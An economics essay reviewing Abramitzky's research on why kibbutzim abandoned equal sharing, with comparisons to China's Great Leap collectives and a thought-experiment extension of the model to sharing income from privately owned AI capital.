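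People decide whether to join a kibbutz before they know what they will earn. With K at 40, staying out and keeping their own assets gives them an even chance of 140 or 80, while joining gives them a certain 110. Both options average 110, so anyone who dislikes risk would join. A member who becomes a high earner may later regret joining, since they would have had 140 outside. But by then their assets belong to the kibbutz, so leaving would bring in only 100, compared with 110 for staying.

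Common wealth keeps high earners from leaving only to the extent that they would forfeit it. If leavers could take their 40 with them, every high earner would leave, and equal sharing would fail however wealthy the kibbutz was. If they instead received a payment of 10, they would forfeit 30, which is just enough to sustain equal sharing.

The founders had similar prospects, which fits the model's starting point fairly well. Members born on a kibbutz had not handed over any property, but their parents had no private property to leave them, so they too would have started life outside the kibbutz with very little.

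The even split between high and low earners is a simplification, and in general the threshold is H minus average earnings. With the same H and L, it would be 12 if four-fifths of the members were high earners and 48 if one-fifth were. A kibbutz that admits many low earners therefore needs more common wealth to keep its high earners, which gives it a reason to screen applicants.

Among the 102 working members described earlier, those with a master's degree averaged about 1,400 shekels a month more after the reform than they had under equal pay. If the new wages matched what city employers would have paid, the housing and other communal goods had to be worth roughly that much or more to keep a typical member of this group in the kibbutz under equal pay. A member with an offer from a high-tech firm would have needed more.

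People also rarely learn their earning power all at once. Abramitzky extends the model so that members learn only their odds of becoming a high earner. Suppose the odds are even on average and nobody is more than 90% sure of earning 100 rather than 40. The most confident member could then expect to earn 94 outside. A K of 24 would keep even a member who did not mind risk, and a cautious one would stay for less. So equal sharing is easier to sustain when people remain unsure of their prospects.

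### Unequal pay or fewer high earners

A kibbutz whose K is 20 could also keep paying everyone equally and let the high earners leave. They would earn 100 each in the city. The low earners would take over the leavers' share of the common wealth, so each would have 40 in earnings and 40 in wealth, or 80 in total. Each group would end up with what it gets under the unequal split of 100 and 80. A kibbutz below the threshold can therefore reduce equality, lose its high earners, or do some of both, and the basic model does not predict which.

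This result depends on the remaining members being able to divide what the leavers gave up. They could divide farm profits but not a park or a swimming pool, which is no more useful to each of them after half the members have gone. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2005), the first draft of the paper, treats common wealth as shared amenities of this second kind. If K is 20 and the high earners leave, each low earner has only 60, with 40 from earnings and 20 from amenities. Paying the high earners enough to stay would give each low earner 80. Low earners in a poor kibbutz could thus gain from unequal pay if the high earners would otherwise leave.

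Equal sharing can fail because K falls or because the difference between H and L grows. Israel's high-tech boom in the 1990s increased the difference. If H rises from 100 to 130 in the example, the threshold rises to 45, and a kibbutz with K at 40 now falls below it. Abramitzky argues that the boom cannot explain why some kibbutzim kept equal sharing and others did not, because Israel is small and members everywhere could take the same jobs. The boom could still help explain why so many kibbutzim changed within a few years of one another. Abramitzky also found that kibbutz membership tended to be lower when the Israeli economy grew faster, but the correlation was weak (−0.22 for 1966 to 2000).

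Heavy debt can make K negative. If each member owes 10, a high earner and a low earner together have 120 to live on if they stay and 140 if they both leave without the debt, so no division of the 120 will keep them both. On this reasoning, the most indebted kibbutzim could not have saved themselves by changing their pay rules alone. They also needed their creditors to cancel some of the debt, or members with other reasons to stay.

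### The test on 184 kibbutzim

To test the model, Abramitzky gathered data on 184 kibbutzim, about 70% of the total, each rated on a four-step scale of equality from a safety net at the bottom to full equal sharing at the top. The sample excludes about 40 kibbutzim that had not yet decided how to pay their members, many of which were presumably still sharing equally. Abramitzky also left out 16 religious kibbutzim. Because they had escaped the financial crisis, the model would predict that they kept equal sharing, and many did, but their religious commitment could also explain this.

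Before the crisis, members of different kibbutzim had similar living standards because the movements recommended how much each kibbutz should spend per member. After the guarantees between kibbutzim ended, each had to rely on its own wealth, so Abramitzky could examine whether richer kibbutzim stayed more equal.

No single figure captures a kibbutz's wealth, so Abramitzky used several:

- Negotiators of the debt settlement sorted kibbutzim into four groups in 1994. They judged 31 to be strong, 42 to have suffered somewhat, 104 to be in worse trouble but able to repay in the end, and 27 to be unable to repay without help.
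- The credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet rated kibbutzim in 1995 and again in 2002.
- Balance sheets for 2000 listed each kibbutz's fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery.

Abramitzky also combined these measures into a single wealth score. On every measure, richer kibbutzim had kept more equality, even after he allowed for differences in membership, founding year, household size, land per member and average age.

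In the 2007 draft, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in the wealth score raised the predicted chance of full equal sharing from 13.6% to 25.8% and lowered the chance of being in the least equal group from 56.8% to 35.6%. In the *Online Appendix* to the published paper, the same increase raised the chance of full equal sharing by 11.3 percentage points, from 16.0% to about 27%.

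These are large effects, but full equal sharing was far from certain even in a rich kibbutz. The appendix figures extend the slope for an average kibbutz in a straight line. The statistical model's curve instead gives a chance of about 30%, and a kibbutz needed to be roughly two standard deviations above average in wealth to have an even chance of full equal sharing. These chances are low partly because the scale defines full equality strictly. Still, wealth changed the odds much less sharply than it would have under a single threshold. Kibbutzim may have had different thresholds, and the measures of wealth are imprecise.

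The model also implies that fewer people should leave a richer kibbutz under equal sharing. Of the two secular movements, only Artzi included children in its count of leavers, so the *Online Appendix* gives separate results for each. One step up the four-step credit rating was associated with an exit rate about 1.1 percentage points lower in Takam and 0.4 points lower in Artzi. The average exit rate in the 2007 draft was about 6%. The exit data start in 1987, but the first rating dates from 1995, so a kibbutz that lost many of its best earners in the late 1980s could have received a poor rating as a result. Some of the causation may therefore run from exit to wealth.

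### Wealth compared with belief

Sociologists who studied the kibbutzim attributed the decline of equal sharing to a loss of socialist belief. Abramitzky tested this with three measures: whether a kibbutz belonged to the more socialist Artzi movement, what share of its members voted for the socialist parties in 1996, and how much that share fell between 1984 and 2003.

In Abramitzky's 2007 draft, belonging to Artzi raised the predicted chance of full equal sharing from 13.5% to 23% among kibbutzim of similar wealth. That difference of 9.5 percentage points is about half the lead of almost 20 points that Abramitzky later reported. It was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when Abramitzky measured wealth by the 1994 grouping or the credit rating alone. In the 2005 draft, Abramitzky had found no effect of movement membership.

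In the 2007 draft, wealth alone accounted for 14% of the variation in equality between kibbutzim, ideology alone for 6%, and the two together for 17%. Abramitzky concluded from this that economic forces mattered more than belief. Wealth and ideology together left 83% of the variation unexplained.

The abstract of the published paper no longer ranks wealth and ideology, and Abramitzky says there only that ideology "facilitates income equality". The *Online Appendix* gives a good reason for caution about ranking them. One standard deviation more ideology adds 7.7 percentage points to the chance of full equal sharing, compared with 11.3 for wealth. Each estimate has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of about 3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The appendix also complicates an earlier finding that ideology had no bearing on exit, because Takam kibbutzim where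 the socialist vote fell further lost more members, although the link in Artzi was too weak to be clear.

Belief is also harder to measure than debt. In the average kibbutz, about 90% of voters chose Labour or Meretz, the two parties that Abramitzky counted as socialist, and most kibbutzim were within 8 percentage points of that. Labour by then supported a free market "with a soul", so a vote for it is weak evidence that someone wanted equal pay. Measuring belief this crudely usually makes its influence look weaker than it is.

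The fall in the socialist vote is measured up to 2003, when many kibbutzim had already introduced unequal pay. Abramitzky and Ben-Porath found in surveys that this reform increased members' support for free-market policies. Part of the apparent loss of ideology may therefore have followed the change in pay, in which case this measure would overstate the influence of belief.

Comparing kibbutzim also cannot reveal the effect of a belief that nearly all of them shared. Socialist ideology may have been essential for equal sharing to start, even if it explains little about which kibbutzim gave it up first. Abramitzky argues that because kibbutz members were unusually ideological, economic forces should matter even more in ordinary organisations. That is plausible for a law firm whose partners divide their profits, since few people joined out of socialist conviction.

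### Group size and age

Abramitzky found that smaller kibbutzim were no more likely to keep equal sharing than larger ones. Economists would expect equal sharing to be harder in a large group, where people can free ride with less chance of being noticed. Kibbutzim in the main sample had between 51 and 1,007 members, with an average of 317. The result was the same with membership figures from 1984, before many people left. In some regressions in the *Online Appendix*, larger kibbutzim kept slightly more equality, but this difference disappears when Abramitzky uses the combined wealth score.

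Abramitzky's explanation is that even a large kibbutz is small enough for gossip and disapproval to work. If so, the result cannot be extended to a city or a country, because no community in the sample is large enough for its members to be strangers.

Kibbutzim with older members were less equal in several of the 2007 regressions, although retired people had the most to lose from pay based on earnings. Abramitzky suggests that older members depended on younger ones for their income and would have lost even more if the young had left. These kibbutzim may also have had a high average age because many young people had already left. The link between age and equality is no longer statistically clear in the appendix regressions that include both wealth and ideology scores.

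### Were the losses a matter of luck?

The test is most convincing if the crisis hit kibbutzim more or less at random, and Abramitzky argues that it largely did. When the government ended high inflation in 1985, the damage to a kibbutz depended on exactly when it had taken out its loans. Some kibbutzim had also invested with an adviser who went bankrupt and could not return their money. So two equally well-run kibbutzim could easily end up with very different debts.

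But each kibbutz decided how much to borrow. A kibbutz that chose careful treasurers might have avoided large loans, and it may also have been better run in other ways. Its members might then have been more willing to keep sharing, even if common wealth had no effect of its own.

Belief could also have influenced borrowing. A kibbutz more attached to its communal children's houses might have borrowed less to enlarge family homes and also kept equal pay for longer. Controlling for movement membership and votes would remove only part of this effect, because both are rough measures of belief.

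The wealth measures also mix bad luck with other factors. The credit ratings took account of debt per member, repayment forecasts, the mix of industries and land value, so a kibbutz near a growing city could owe its good rating partly to its location. The 1994 grouping is closer to the crisis and gives much the same result as the 1995 rating. Both predate most of the pay reforms, so the reforms can hardly have caused them. The 2002 rating came later, but Abramitzky points out that successful reforms should have improved a kibbutz's rating, which would make the link between wealth and equality look weaker.

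The evidence that richer kibbutzim stayed more equal is stronger than the evidence that wealth alone was the reason. A direct test would check whether the kibbutzim that came out of the crisis richer already differed from the others before it. That is difficult, because Dun & Bradstreet did not rate kibbutzim then and Abramitzky found systematic balance sheets only for 2000.

Even if wealth was the cause, it need not have worked by making people reluctant to leave. A kibbutz struggling with debt might have introduced unequal pay to get its members to work harder, which would produce the same link between low wealth and low equality. The exit figures fit the idea that wealth kept people from leaving, but they have the timing problem already described. Every kibbutz made leavers give up nearly all of the common wealth, so Abramitzky could not compare them with kibbutzim that let people take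 their share.

### Effort, loyalty and a dislike of inequality

The model treats H and L as fixed, so nobody works less when pay is equal. In the 2005 draft, Abramitzky explicitly assumes that peer pressure has solved this problem. The assumption makes equal sharing look easier than it may be. Suppose everyone in the earlier example produced 10% less under equal pay. Average earnings would fall from 70 to 63, while a high earner could still make 100 outside, so the threshold would rise from 30 to 37.

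Loyalty, by contrast, lowers the amount of common wealth that equal sharing requires. Leaving a kibbutz meant leaving friends, neighbours and often parents. If a high earner would give up 10 a year to avoid that, then common wealth of 20 is enough for equal sharing, because the two together reach the threshold of 30. The 2005 draft uses family size and the amount of land as proxies for the difficulty of leaving, and reports that this difficulty supported equality. In the 2007 draft, neither proxy had a clear effect. In the *Online Appendix*, land has a clear effect but family size does not, and land could just as well count as common wealth.

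Some members may also have wanted equality for its own sake, and the model would look almost the same if they did. A planner who wants to insure people against low earnings and one who thinks an extra shekel does more good in a poorer person's hands will both choose equal payments whenever high earners are willing to stay. In a survey of more than a thousand members in the late 1960s, "establishment of a just society" was the most important aim, and three economic security aims, taken together, came second. Abramitzky argues that even a just society is partly a form of insurance, but the answers fit an ethical commitment to equality at least as well.

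These other motives make it hard to treat wealth and belief as rival explanations. Suppose two kibbutzim have common wealth of 28 and 18, and loyalty and socialist belief are together worth another 15 to a high earner in each. The totals are 43 and 33, so both can share equally. If belief then weakens everywhere and the 15 falls to 5, the totals become 33 and 23, and only the richer kibbutz stays above 30 and can keep sharing equally. Anyone comparing the two afterwards would find that they differ in wealth but not in belief, even though neither had lost any wealth.

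## Exit of high earners

Common wealth matters in Abramitzky's model because high earners would otherwise leave. In *The effect of redistribution on migration*, Abramitzky (2009) used the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995 to test whether high earners were the most likely to leave. Each census gave a long questionnaire to a fifth of households. About 4% of the population (a fifth of a fifth) answered it both times, so Abramitzky could compare the same people twelve years apart, including those who had left or joined a kibbutz.

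### Who left

The sample contained 1,577 Jewish adults who were aged 21 to 54 and living in a kibbutz in 1983. Of these, 343 (22%) had left by 1995. Members with more education and those in academic and managerial jobs were more likely to leave.

Skilled people move from villages to cities in many countries, so their leaving kibbutzim at higher rates does not alone prove that equal pay drove them out. Abramitzky compared the leavers with people who moved to cities from other rural places in Israel. Those places lost a larger share of their residents than the kibbutzim did, but skill and education made less difference to who left. Equal pay can explain why skilled members were especially likely to leave kibbutzim, and the high cost of leaving can explain why fewer people left overall.

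*Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (Abramitzky, 2004), an earlier draft of the study, gives more detail for a slightly different sample of 1,655 residents aged 15 to 54, of whom 397 left.

| In 1983 | Later stayed | Later left |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 35 | 27 |
| At least a high-school diploma | 48% | 54% |
| Academic or managerial job | 8% | 9% |
| Unskilled industrial or service job | 23% | 13% |
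| Average family size | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The gaps between leavers and stayers at the top of the skill range look small, partly because the leavers were much younger, and some were still at school in 1983. A typical member had about a 20% chance of leaving. Among otherwise similar members, those with a high-school diploma were 10 percentage points more likely to leave. Those with an academic or managerial job were 9 points more likely to leave, and those with an unskilled or service job were 9 points less likely. Each extra family member lowered the chance by about 2 points, probably because the whole kibbutz shared the cost of raising children.

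Abramitzky also estimated what each member could have earned in the city. Members whose expected income there was 10% higher were about 3 percentage points more likely to leave. Once the calculation included expected income, education made no further difference, which suggests that educated members left for the pay. But Abramitzky assumed that a member's occupation affects the decision to leave only through income. A manager might also leave because a community of 300 people has few interesting jobs.

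The leavers also seem to have had advantages that the census did not record. Abramitzky estimates that they earned more in the city than stayers with the same education and occupation would have earned there. Nobody can observe what the stayers would have earned, so this result depends heavily on the statistical model. A later version, *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* (Abramitzky 2008), reports the unrecorded advantage for less educated leavers.

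Earlier researchers had not found convincing evidence that kibbutzim were losing their most talented members. One team tested a whole high-school class before graduation. Seven years later, those who had left and those who had stayed did not differ in talent scores, education or jobs. Other researchers relied on former teachers' opinions or on members' ratings of their own talent. These studies were small and were published in 1982, before the debt crisis. The loss of skilled members may have begun later. The linked censuses compare only two years, so they cannot show when it began. By 2001 the secretary of Kibbutz Givat Brenner, whom Abramitzky quotes, was saying, "We have lost some of the best and brightest of our young adults."

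In an indebted kibbutz, such departures make equal sharing harder for everyone who remains. Suppose half of 100 members earn 100 and half earn 40, and the debt costs 10 per head. After the debt payment, an equal share is 60. If 15 high earners and 8 low earners leave, the remaining 77 members must cover the same debt, and average earnings drop from 70 to about 67. The equal share falls to about 54, which gives the remaining high earners more reason to leave.

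### What leavers and newcomers earned outside

Abramitzky's results on how leavers fared in the city changed between versions. In the 2004 draft, he compared 429 leavers with 26,820 people who had always lived outside kibbutzim. Average monthly pay in 1995 was almost identical, at 6,175 shekels for the leavers and 6,203 for the others. But after he adjusted for age, sex and education, leavers in low-skilled jobs earned about 15% more than other people in such jobs, and leavers in high-skilled jobs earned about 17% less. In the published study, leavers earned more than both similar city natives and similar migrants from elsewhere.

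The pattern in the draft may reflect who chose to leave. A cleaner who left a kibbutz gave up a share of the managers' pay, so only an unusually capable cleaner would have gained by leaving, while an engineer could gain without being exceptional. Kibbutzim may also have trained their professionals for work that city employers valued less. How the leavers compared with people already in the city matters little for equal sharing, because a kibbutz lost income if its leavers could earn more than the members who stayed. Both versions indicate that the leavers could.

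Of 16,789 people in the sample who lived outside kibbutzim in 1983, only 90 had joined one by 1995, and they had previously earned about 20% less than people who never joined. In the draft, which covers 67 Israeli-born entrants, the gap is still about 12% when comparing people of the same age, sex, education and occupation. Abramitzky found that low earners were no more likely than others to move to other rural places, so a preference for country life does not explain why lower earners were more likely to join kibbutzim.

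This fits the theory of adverse selection, but the number of entrants is small, and low pay doesn't necessarily mean low ability. Someone who cared little about money might have chosen low-paid work in the city and later joined a kibbutz for its ideals.

### How kibbutzim held members and screened applicants

Several features of kibbutz life made leaving expensive or kept out applicants who might have become a burden. The costs in the last column are partly inferences from how each rule worked.

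| Rule or practice | Effect on leaving or joining | Cost to the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Common property | Leavers received a modest payment but no share of the houses, land or factories | A family could work for decades and leave with very little |
| Goods in kind instead of cash | Members could not build up savings to start again elsewhere | They had no reserve of their own for bad times or old age |
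| Shared pools, sports courts, parks and cultural centres | Leavers lost facilities that most other communities did not have | Members who seldom used them could not spend the money on something else |
| Jobs inside the kibbutz | Leaving meant losing home and job together, and members knew less about outside work | A narrower choice of jobs |
| Training for the kibbutz's own needs | Members' skills were worth less to other employers | Lost careers and earning power |
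| Selection and trial periods | Kibbutzim could reject applicants before they became members | Applicants lived there for a year or two with no guaranteed place |

These rules also discouraged people born on a kibbutz, who could inherit nothing from their parents, from leaving. In Stanford Magazine's *Puzzling Over the Kibbutz Conundrum* (2012), Abramitzky says of leaving that "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house".

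The founders were socialists and had their own reasons to abolish private property and cash, so they need not have intended to trap members. But the rules that made it harder to leave also made members dependent on the fortunes of a single community. When the debt crisis came, members of a failing kibbutz had no private savings to fall back on.

Kibbutzim found it harder to hold on to human capital, the skills and knowledge that members could take with them. For many years they discouraged members from taking the national matriculation exams and did not allow college education. By the 1970s members could study subjects that the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which would have been just as useful outside the kibbutz. These restrictions could backfire, since a member who wanted to be a lawyer had to leave to become one. They also cost the kibbutz money, because under equal sharing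 it received everything its members earned. Later, members pushed for the right to study whatever they chose.

Kibbutzim tightened selection after experimenting with open admission. About 30,000 people moved in from 1980 to 1985, a large number for a movement that had 111,200 people in 1980. Some members complained that the newcomers were less able, although no data were readily available to check this. A central department then took over screening most individual applicants. According to Abramitzky, who interviewed its staff, applicants had to be between 20 and 50, married, and have at least 12 years of schooling and no more than three children. Both spouses needed an occupation in which they could find work in the kibbutz or nearby. They filled in forms about the family's physical and mental health, and a graphologist examined their written CVs. Successful applicants still faced the trial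 period and the members' vote.

Only about a third of kibbutzim took in outsiders. Poor kibbutzim lacked houses and jobs for them, and very rich ones often needed the houses for members' children.

The department paid close attention to education and occupation, and 75% of entrants had finished high school, compared with 53% of the general Jewish population. Entrants had lower wages and smaller flats than that population, but the department did not verify wages or use them to choose among applicants, and it never asked about flat size. Applicants who had done less well in the city than others with similar qualifications could therefore still get in.

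Screening also weakened the insurance that made equal sharing attractive. A kibbutz protected members who fell ill or lost their spouse, but it would not normally have admitted a single parent from outside, and an applicant with a chronic illness probably had little chance of admission. Equal sharing among members therefore relied partly on excluding the people who would have gained most from it.

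### Departures after the pay reform

If equal pay drove skilled members out, fewer of them should have left once their kibbutz let them keep more of their earnings. The linked censuses cannot show whether this happened, because the second one predates nearly all the reforms. The Jerusalem Post reported Getz's finding that the change did not keep members from leaving, but without a breakdown by skill.

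Abramitzky and Lavy counted the students who lived in a kibbutz at the start of tenth grade and outside it by the end of twelfth, to make sure that changes in who lived in each kibbutz did not distort their schooling study. Few students left, and the change over time was the same in kibbutzim that reformed in 1998–2000 as in those that waited until 2003–04. Because teenagers usually move with their parents, this is some evidence about whether engineers and managers left, but it is weak because many skilled members had no children of that age. Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev cite the same result in *The Effect of Changes in the Skill Premium on College Degree Attainment*, so their statement that exit rates were low and nearly identical is not separate evidence.

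Abramitzky and Lavy also note that the kibbutzim that reformed had lost more members in the preceding decade than those that never reformed. This makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. Departures could have slowed after the reform because the members most eager to leave had already gone.

Reports from the kibbutzim are more encouraging, but they are mostly about people moving in. According to Stanford Magazine, Kibbutz Negba went 15 years without a new member, then nearly doubled its membership after reforming its pay. Aviv Leshem, a Kibbutz Movement spokesman quoted by Friedman, recalled high departure rates in 2000 and described a gradual return since then, especially of young families. Higher pay for skilled work may have attracted some of them, but debt relief could also have helped, and neither account separates the two effects.

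### When nobody may leave

A community could also keep its high earners by forbidding them to leave. As part of the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for very rapid industrialisation, the Chinese government merged collective farms into much larger communes in the autumn of 1958 and took away peasants' right to withdraw. Grain output fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. In the 1980s, demographers estimated that between about 16.5 million and 30 million people died in the famine that followed, and some later estimates are considerably higher.

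Lin (1990), in *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961*, argues that losing the right to leave destroyed the discipline that had made members work. Farm work is hard to supervise, so a collective depends on members having their own reasons to keep their agreement. Lin thinks such an agreement can last only in a repeated game, in which the same people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and can respond to what others did before. While members could withdraw, anyone who shirked risked breaking up the collective. Compulsory membership removed that risk and, in Lin's view, turned the repeated game into a one-time game.

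Suppose a family gets 80 a year from farming alone and 100 from a collective in which everyone works hard. A family that shirks while the others work gets the equivalent of 110, counting the effort it saves. If everyone shirks, each family gets 60. If families can leave and the others respond to shirking by withdrawing, the shirker gains 10 in the first year and loses 20 in every later year, so working hard is the better choice. If nobody can leave, the others may have to keep supporting the shirker. Every family is then tempted to shirk, and all of them could end up with 60.

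In theory, the families in this example could keep each other working even without a right to leave. They would still farm together the following year, so they could punish a shirker by shirking too. That would leave the shirker with 60, less than the 80 it would get by farming alone. Lin's argument is more persuasive if joint punishment is hard to organise. A family can leave without waiting for its neighbours to agree, and it has reason to do so as soon as the collective gives it less than 80.

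Lin and Yang's *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine* reviews a 1993 symposium on the dispute in the *Journal of Comparative Economics*. There, the economist Bentley MacLeod took nearly the opposite position to Lin, arguing that leaving has to be costly because otherwise members could shirk for a while and then quit. If a family in the example forfeited assets worth 15 a year on leaving, it would have 65 outside the collective instead of 80, and shirking would be riskier.

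Kibbutz rules combined elements of both theories. Members were free to leave, so a kibbutz that treated its workers badly could lose them, but those who left gave up enough to deter members from shirking and then leaving.

### The evidence for Lin's argument

Lin uses total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour, land, equipment and other inputs combined, because a harvest can fall simply because fewer people are farming less land. According to Lin and Yang, productivity dropped suddenly in 1959 and stayed low until 1978. It rose when the government returned farming to individual households between 1978 and 1984. Lin estimated the gain from this change at 20%, and another team put it at 32%.

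Several other changes might account for the low productivity. The communes may have been too large to manage, but Lin and Yang reply that productivity should then have recovered soon after the government moved day-to-day management to smaller production teams, and it did not. Another possible cause is a policy of making every area grow its own grain, even where other crops did better. In a separate study, Lin and a co-author estimated that departures from the earlier crop pattern changed the productivity of land by no more than 3% in any year.

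Bad weather explains less than the Chinese government long maintained. Natural disasters hit about 15% of the sown area in 1959–61, twice the share in the three years before. In 1962 and 1963 they hit 13%, yet the harvest grew.

The most serious rival explanation is that the government took workers and land away from farming. Some 41 million people, about a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. The area sown with grain then shrank by nearly 10% in 1959. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, attribute the disaster to a systemic failure of central planning that diverted resources from farming to industry. Yang had earlier joined Lin in defending Lin's hypothesis.

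The two explanations are compatible. Taking workers away reduces the harvest even if those who remain work just as hard. It could also lower measured productivity, because the people who left were usually the best workers and a simple headcount treats all workers as equal. But a sudden transfer of labour explains the collapse of 1959 better than it explains the two decades of low productivity that followed.

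Lin's critics also questioned whether membership had been voluntary before 1958. If officials had already been forcing peasants to join and stay, peasants had lost the right to leave earlier than Lin assumes, and the bumper harvest of 1958 would count against the theory.

The gains after 1978 do not settle the matter either. Households could keep more of what they grew, which would have encouraged them to work harder whether or not they had ever been free to leave a commune. Lin and Yang themselves call this evidence indirect. They report that the symposium ended with some agreement that losing exit rights had reduced productivity, but Lin was one of the disputants. The size, management and workforce of farms also changed when the right to leave disappeared, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in productivity was due to compulsion.

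The claim has also become narrower. In 1990 Lin proposed that the loss of exit rights was the main cause of a catastrophe that he said killed 30 million people. He and Yang later said that the hypothesis was meant to explain the fall in farm output, and that the famine needed a separate explanation. City residents had a legal right to grain rations, while peasants had to deliver fixed quotas to the state and live on whatever remained.

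### Departures as a warning

Members were free to leave, which limited how much a kibbutz could take from its high earners. Departures also showed the other members when equal sharing was failing. Members left in large numbers in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Abramitzky and Lavy recount that talk of major reform began then. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that older members came to support unequal pay partly because they knew their children wanted it and might otherwise leave. A member of Kibbutz Gesher reported that most of the "strong" members had said that "they don't want to carry on their back those who don't earn", a complaint that implied they might leave.

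Chinese leaders in 1958 had cut themselves off from this kind of warning. They accepted wildly exaggerated harvest estimates, and Mao, believing the grain problem solved, proposed growing grain on only a third of the sown land. Peasants could see the actual crop, but they could no longer withdraw. Mass withdrawals might have been evidence against the official figures, although a government so committed to its campaign might have ignored them too.

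Departures are a biased sign of discontent because they come mainly from people with good prospects elsewhere. A dissatisfied engineer was more likely to leave a kibbutz than a dissatisfied pensioner. Departures can also come late. Members who would forfeit a house and a lifetime's savings will stay until conditions become much worse, so discontent can spread for years without showing up in the exit rate. The forfeiture rules let a kibbutz share more of its income, but they also made it slower to learn that members were unhappy. Even after departures rose, most kibbutzim took about a decade to change how they paid people.

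When people cannot leave, planners, whether officials or AI systems, have to learn about their own failures in other ways, such as votes, complaints or statistics. China's harvest figures were useless for this because the officials who reported them had inflated them.

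## Who could leave an AI-run allocation, and with what

Kibbutzim had the most trouble keeping members whose skills would earn a lot elsewhere. If AI did most of the productive work, skills might earn little anywhere, and the people with the most to gain from leaving would be those who owned the machines.

### When skills earn little

In Abramitzky's model, a kibbutz with equal numbers of high and low earners needs enough common wealth to keep its high earners from leaving. The amount needed per head is half the gap between what the two groups could earn outside, so if they could earn 100 and 40, the kibbutz needs 30. If AI pushed those earnings down to 50 and 45, it would need only 2.5. If human work earned nothing, any amount of common wealth would be enough, because nobody could earn more by leaving.

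The gap might widen before it closed. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to rise for people who do "weak link" tasks, which are essential to production but hard to automate. Workers whom machines can fully replace would earn no more than the machines cost to run. Suppose one worker in ten then earns 160 and the rest earn 20. Average earnings are 34, so the threshold (the high earner's wage minus the average) is 126. A community that began sharing equally at that stage would need more than four times the common wealth of the original example.

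How long this stage would last depends on how much work machines remain unable to do. Korinek describes simulations he ran with Donghyun Suh. If AI can do every task within 20 years, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while output ends up growing by 18% a year. If it takes only five years, wages start to collapse in the third year. In another simulation, machines never become able to do some tasks. A burst of automation lowers wages, but they recover as capital accumulates and labour becomes scarce again. Skilled people could then have a reason to leave again.

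Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task, or capital that keeps growing forever without its return falling below what savers demand. Albrecht finds it more plausible that capital's share rises to perhaps 60% or 70% and stops there, because each extra machine adds less value than the one before and fast progress soon makes existing machines obsolete. If wages made up a third of all income, differences in skill would still matter.

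### When some people own the machines

Kibbutz members pooled their property before they knew what they would earn, but AI capital is already privately owned, most of it by a few people. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts the Gini coefficient for wealth in the United States at 0.75 and for publicly traded shares at well over 0.9. The coefficient is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Private companies, in which small investors usually cannot buy a stake, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%.

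Abramitzky's condition for keeping high earners can be adapted to owners. The extension that follows is not part of Abramitzky's work, and it is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Suppose that human work earns nothing and that everyone lives on income from AI capital. One owner's capital yields k a year, and the average for the whole population is m. Under equal sharing, everyone receives m. An owner who leaves keeps a fraction f of k. The owner therefore stays only if

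m ≥ f × k, which is the same as f ≤ m/k.

An owner with twice the average capital will stay if leaving means losing at least half of it. The loss has to be at least 90% for an owner with ten times the average, and 99% for one with 100 times the average. People who left a kibbutz could take almost none of the value of its houses and factories, but an engineer kept all of the value of their training. The share of AI capital that an owner could take lies somewhere between these two cases.

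A community could also share only part of the income. If it takes a fraction t of all income from capital and pays the money out equally, an owner who stays receives (1 − t)k + tm. That is at least as much as the owner could get by leaving if

t ≤ (1 − f)/(1 − m/k).

The table gives the highest tax at which an owner would still stay.

| Owner's capital | Leaver keeps 90% | Leaver keeps 50% | Leaver keeps 10% |
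|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the average | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times the average | 11% | 56% | 100% |
| 100 times the average | 10% | 51% | 91% |

For very rich owners, the highest workable tax is almost the same as the share of their capital that they would lose by leaving.

Suppose one person in a population of 100 owns all the capital, which yields 100 a year, and could take half of it abroad. If the community taxes the yield at 50.5% and shares the revenue equally, the owner stays and everyone receives about 0.5 from the tax. If it insists on equal incomes, the owner leaves with capital yielding 50, and the other 99 people divide the remaining 50, which also gives them about 0.5 each. Low earners in Abramitzky's model face the same choice between paying high earners to stay and dividing what they leave behind. But the other 99 people do equally well either way only if the machines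 left behind keep running. If the machines stop working without the owner's software, those people get nothing and would have been better off with the 50.5% tax.

This extension leaves out several things that could change the result:

- Some owners would stay out of loyalty or because they approve of sharing. This might matter less for the richest. If staying were worth an extra m to an owner with 100 times the average, leaving would still have to cost 98% of the capital.
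- Leavers need somewhere to go. If every country shared on the same terms, an owner would gain nothing by moving.
- High taxes could discourage investment and so reduce m even if nobody left.
- Owners can stay and fight the sharing rule.
- A government can seize property by force, which a kibbutz could not do.
- The owner might not be a person. Growiec and colleagues consider a "dual" economy in which AI systems accumulate capital of their own and the human part of the economy shrinks towards nothing in relative terms. An AI system would have no family or home town to keep it in one place.

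### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax on residents worth $1 billion or more. Above a narrow phase-in range, it would have taken 5% of their whole fortune. Its drafters tried to stop people from avoiding the tax by leaving. As the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* explains, the tax applied to everyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. Someone with $20 billion who moved away that spring would still have owed $1 billion.

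Backdating has limits. In *Billionaire Tax Explained*, the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge to the rule and warned that billionaires who left would stop paying California income tax in later years. Anyone who saw the proposal coming could also move before the cut-off date. According to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), Google co-founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page began cutting ties with the state in anticipation of the tax. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he would stay for eight years and made a deal with his company to help him pay without losing his ownership stake.

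Three billionaires are too few to show how many would have left. We can also infer little from their choices about whether AI businesses would have moved, because Proposition 40 taxed people according to where they lived. An owner could have escaped a later tax of the same kind by moving out of California and leaving the offices and data centres there.

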